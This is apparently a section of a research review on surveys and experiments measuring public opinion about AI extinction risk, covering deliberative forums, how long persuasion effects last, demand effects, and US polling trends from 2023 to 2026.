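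In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median overstates how far the typical person moved. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so a few people crossing a boundary could make the median jump from 50% to the middle of another range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

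| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views apparently changed the most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, and people who had just found the arguments surprising may have decided that they had known little before. The fall among experts comes from two people.

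The study had no control group, and its participants were unusual because they had chosen to attend an evening lecture on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their reaction may be a poor guide to how other people would respond to the same talk.

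Without a control group, the study also can't show why attendees' answers changed. They may have been persuaded by the arguments, by Soares's manner, or by seeing a Harvard audience take the subject seriously. Outside news probably wasn't the cause, since the event lasted about an hour. Some may have given a higher number because they thought it was expected, though the survey was anonymous. The comparison also leaves out 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey, and some of them may have left without answering again because they found the talk unconvincing.

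The organizers could have assigned seats by lottery and had the losers answer the same two surveys at home as a control group. That would have measured the effect of the whole event. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker, they would also have needed some people to read a transcript without Soares's name or hear someone else make the same case.

The results also don't measure how carefully the audience thought. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimate tended to become more confident, and see this as a sign of genuine updating. But people can also become more confident because a fluent speaker has made a hard question seem simple. Asking audience members to write down Kestin's best counterargument would have been more informative.

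### What do people think after a balanced briefing?

The University of Maryland's survey on autonomous weapons also covered five proposals for domestic AI regulation. The 1,202 respondents read background information and, for most proposals, arguments on both sides. Experts from each side had reviewed the text, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports how many respondents found each argument convincing. Where a proposal had several arguments on one side, the table gives the lowest and highest figures.

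| Proposal | Arguments for: convincing | Arguments against: convincing | Favored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes important decisions before use | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained AI | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% |
| Label deepfakes | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% |
| Seek a treaty banning autonomous weapons | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% |

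Many people found an argument against a rule convincing and still wanted the rule. For example, 69% were convinced that testing would give federal officials too much power over AI, and 79% favored testing, so at least 48% did both. This is some evidence that people can weigh costs against benefits, but it could also mean that they call almost any reasonable paragraph "somewhat convincing".

The closest thing to a race frame was the argument that mentioned an advantage for enemies, which was made against the weapons treaty and convinced 60%. The briefing also said that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could escape human control, while others find this fear exaggerated, but none of the six proposals was about preventing a loss of control.

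People in that survey gave their opinions only after the briefing. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers questions first, then reads a balanced briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 with 254 participants and control groups totaling 340 people. The agenda was a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, health care and housing, so participants had little opportunity to discuss extinction or competition with China.

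In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as asking the user before completing an action. The lab also ran two forums with Meta on privacy and the governance of wearable devices, which it describes in *AI Wearables*.

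The best-documented citizens' assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered, and drew 40 by weighted lottery. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that members left with a more favorable view of AI on average. The change was statistically significant in an exit survey of 39 people, but there was no control group. The host was an AI research center whose professor gave the introductory talk, though members rated its neutrality highly. Arnesen, Tai and Serban also note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that deliberative polling increased optimism about AI in earlier research.

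The Swiss assembly's 20 proposals covered subjects such as retraining, copyright and cybercrime. None was about extinction or a race between countries, although 63% of the people in the earlier survey were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Some of that concern appeared in the preamble, where members called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously. They also said AI might be developing too fast for politics and urged the authorities to act "without delay". So people can deliberate for four days, come to like AI more, and still consider the matter urgent.

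Different agendas probably explain much of the contrast with Harvard. An audience became more worried after an hour on extinction, while an assembly became more favorable to AI after four days on jobs, schools and data. Neither result shows what informed people in general would think about AI.

Two public exercises in 2026 also focused on near-term problems. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting of 99 people that produced proposals on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. California invited every resident to contribute to an online consultation. Participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable, limiting the burden of AI's resource use, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Because they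 chose whether to take part, their priorities may differ from those of Californians as a whole.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. They dispute the assumption behind "If we slow down, China wins" that each country would rather race whatever the other does. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters eat best if they all hold their positions, but each may leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others will stay. If they are right, both countries would prefer a shared slowdown they could verify, and a choice between safety rules and beating China leaves out that option.

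## Do the effects last outside the survey?

In nearly all the experiments on AI messages, people give their opinions within minutes of seeing a text. A campaigner needs the effect to last until people vote or contact a politician, and needs people to read the text without being paid. Persuasion researchers have measured how much these two conditions matter, mostly with messages on other subjects.

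### How much of an effect remains?

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports on 18 survey experiments, most of them repeats of published ones, in which people answered the same questions again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the original effect remained. Larger effects did not last better than smaller ones, so the small effects of AI messages won't necessarily disappear faster.

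Coppock expected the effects of messages that gave people new information to last longer than those of messages that only drew attention to something people already had in mind. The effects he expected to last longest, all from informative messages, kept 58% of their strength on average, while those he expected to fade fastest kept 18%. But about 85% of the weight in the 18% average comes from one very precise experiment, in which people were told what most economists thought about various policies. That experiment's effect kept only 15% of its strength, while the other five in the group average about 37%.

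That one experiment is unusually relevant to AI because many extinction-risk appeals rely on the signatures of prominent experts. Hoes and Gilardi measured a rise of roughly a quarter point in perceived existential risk. If 15% of that rise lasted ten days, about 0.04 points would remain, and if 58% lasted, about 0.15 would.

The best evidence over a longer period comes from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 3,571 paid online workers to read either nothing or one of five real opinion pieces arguing for libertarian positions, for example on taxes or veterans' health care. The pieces immediately moved opinion on their subjects by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. About half of the effect remained after 10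 days, and almost all of that remained after 30. Coppock and colleagues suggest that the boost in attention fades within days while readers retain the information.

Results on climate change are less encouraging for campaigners. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 2,588 people saw either one persuasive message or three. Three messages persuaded no more people than one did, but their effect lasted longer. A week later, 83% of the effect remained after three messages and 32% after one. By eight weeks this difference had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. Battiston and colleagues could no longer detect the effects of their AI messages after about two months.

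### Do people say what the researcher wants to hear?

Participants who guess the purpose of a study may give the answer they think will please the researcher, which psychologists call a demand effect. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested this by repeating five well-known experiments, including the one about a white supremacist rally, with more than 12,000 people. Some participants, chosen at random, were told what the researchers expected to find. Knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference to the results. Paying people to confirm it sometimes changed the results, but not on average. A more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the likely impact is limited.

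*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses another possible explanation, that people ignored the hint because they weren't reading carefully. If so, demand effects would be small, but the messages themselves would also have had less effect than they would on attentive readers.

The reassurance applies mainly to experiments with separate groups, where each person sees only one version of a text and would have to guess what the others saw to work out the study's purpose. People can guess the purpose much more easily when they answer the same question before and after the message, as in Existential Risk Observatory's surveys and at the Harvard talk.

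### Messages people have already heard

Many people in recent control groups had already heard warnings about AI, so a small effect could mean that the tested warning doesn't work, or that earlier warnings had already changed people's views. No published study seems to have measured how much earlier warnings about AI reduce the effect of later ones.

The opinion-piece experiments suggest that arguments may move people less if they have heard them before. Coppock and colleagues also showed four of the pieces to 2,181 journalists, legislative staff and other professionals, who had presumably heard more of the arguments already. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for the online workers who read the same four. Among the workers, the piece on climate change, a subject most people have heard a lot about, had the smallest effect. Firmer existing opinions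 could also explain both results.

Repeated exposure to threatening messages doesn't seem to make them less frightening, at least in the short run. In *Fanning the flames or burning out?*, people read a different threatening story about climate change on each of three consecutive days, and their fear did not fade. So someone who has read ten posts about extinction from AI may find the eleventh just as unpleasant, even if it no longer changes their opinion.

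### Readers who are paid

The online workers spent two to four minutes on each opinion piece. Newspaper readers can skip anything that looks boring or disagreeable, so Coppock and colleagues say their results may be an upper bound on the effects outside the survey. They cite an experiment that randomly sent people in Virginia one of two Washington newspapers. The papers had little effect on opinions about political events, but each increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. In another experiment they cite, newspaper articles had large effects on some attitudes in a laboratory but affected only one of 17 outcomes in the field. Many people in the field experiments may not have read what they received.

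Paid participants may also differ from the public in other ways. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that people recruited through Prolific differed substantially from a nationally representative sample of similar age and sex. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues and the Existential Risk Observatory all used Prolific. People with different opinions can still react to a message in the same way, so differences between samples are a bigger problem for estimates of how worried the public is than for treatment effects.

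The choice of sample may matter more for how long effects last. Coppock ran three of the experiments both on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online work, and on a nationally representative sample. For arguments about free trade, 49% of the effect remained among the online workers and 12% in the national sample. For senators' statements about government spending, the figures were 60% and 21%. The third experiment showed little difference between the samples. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the lasting effects reported for the opinion pieces may also be somewhat too high.

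A message's effect on national opinion also depends on how many people read it. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even a very successful opinion piece reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If it changed the minds of a tenth of them, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points. Jacob Coxon's post reached far more people, but someone counted as a viewer on X may have only glanced at it. Suppose that a quarter of adults read the post, that the share of those readers worried about extinction rose by 7 points, and that half of that increase lasted. National concern would rise by less than one point, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

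### What happened to public opinion?

Many warnings about AI and speeches about an AI race could still add up to a visible effect. The best way to look for one is to compare answers to the same question over several years, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI are rare.

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and YouGov (2025) give later results. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University (2026) asks workers whether they are concerned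 that AI may make their jobs obsolete.

| Share of Americans, % | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46 (April), 43 (Nov.) | 36 (Nov.–Dec.) | 37 (March), 43 (June) | — |
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40 | — | 31 | 39 |
| Workers concerned about their jobs becoming obsolete (Quinnipiac University) | 24 | — | 21 | 30 |

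Concern about extinction was higher in April 2023, the month before the Center for AI Safety released its statement, than at the end of 2024. If warnings steadily increased public alarm, we would expect the opposite. But an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had already made news by April 2023, so that month is not a baseline free of warnings. Concern recovered in 2025, although the rise from March to June was barely larger than chance would explain.

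In Pew's surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when both ChatGPT and extinction warnings became widely known. The overall share has hardly changed since, but from 2023 to 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Political groups have moved apart as well. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September 2026. Eom and colleagues had found a gap of only 2 points on a similar question in October 2025. The questions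 were worded differently, but together these results give reason to doubt that the parties still share worry about AI as much as they did. They don't show that warnings caused the split. Liberals may have become more worried because a president they distrust was promoting the AI industry.

Support for slowing down is harder to track. In 2023, the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey found that 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*). *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans in the same year. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too fast (cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial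 Intelligence*). Excluding the 19% of AIMS respondents who were uncertain raises the 2023 figure from 49% to 60%, so the 10-point difference between the two polls may not reflect a change in opinion. By September 2026, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

New questions can make concern seem to have surged. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's figure in June 2025 was 43%, but its question was about the end of the human race, which is a more extreme idea than a threat to survival, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is a change in opinion.

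AI remains a low priority for voters. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Because 25% expected extinction but didn't rank AI that high, only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, barely above the 6% among all voters. There seems to be no comparable polling series going back to 2023, and none that tracks how many people would accept fewer safety rules to beat China.

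### Why the trends can't isolate the effect of a message

People had many other reasons to change their minds in these years. McClain and Park report that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. RealClearPolling describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. A slight majority told Quinnipiac University (2026) in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected. AI agents also caused security incidents. Any of this could have raised concern even if nobody had talked about extinction or a race.

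Other changes, such as growing use of AI, may have lowered concern. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. If using it reassures them, warnings could have raised concern by several points while growing use lowered it by the same amount, leaving the average flat.

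People can also interpret the same question differently at different times. In October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and then what they had been thinking about when they answered (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). Of those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed, compared with 31% of those who also considered society. So if layoffs and data centers now come to mind more often than chatbots do, polls could show more concern even if people's views on each of these subjects haven't changed.

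### Do the older results still apply?

The 2018 arms-race experiment and the 2020 Delaware experiment both predate ChatGPT, and most of their participants had little experience of AI to compare with what they read. People who use AI every day have their own experience to judge by, so a single sentence may influence them less. But AI can also do far more now, which makes warnings easier to believe, as the reaction to a real incident in the Engagious dial tests suggests. The same text could have a smaller or larger effect today, and the original results can't show which.

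Climate research gives another reason not to rely on single experiments. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated tests of three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that they persuade people. It then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six had significant effects.

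| Finding about AI messages | Original test | Repeated since? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction headlines raise perceived existential risk | February 2024 | Yes, by the same researchers in June 2024; Roniger's articles had a similar effect |
| They don't reduce concern about present harms | February 2024 | Yes, in May and June 2024 by the same researchers, with one mixed result |
| Extinction moves people to act less than job losses do | October 2025 | Yes, in Britain in March 2026, with a different method |
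| An article urging the US to stay ahead of China doesn't raise support for military AI | June 2018 | No |
| An article on the risk of war lowers that support | June 2018 | No |
| Earlier dates for job losses don't increase worry | March 2024 | No |
| A pessimistic statement about jobs raises demand for political action | October–November 2024 | No |

The two race results are the oldest in the table, and the politics around them has changed a great deal since. Even the repeated results on distraction come from five months in 2024, when far fewer people had seen AI do their work.
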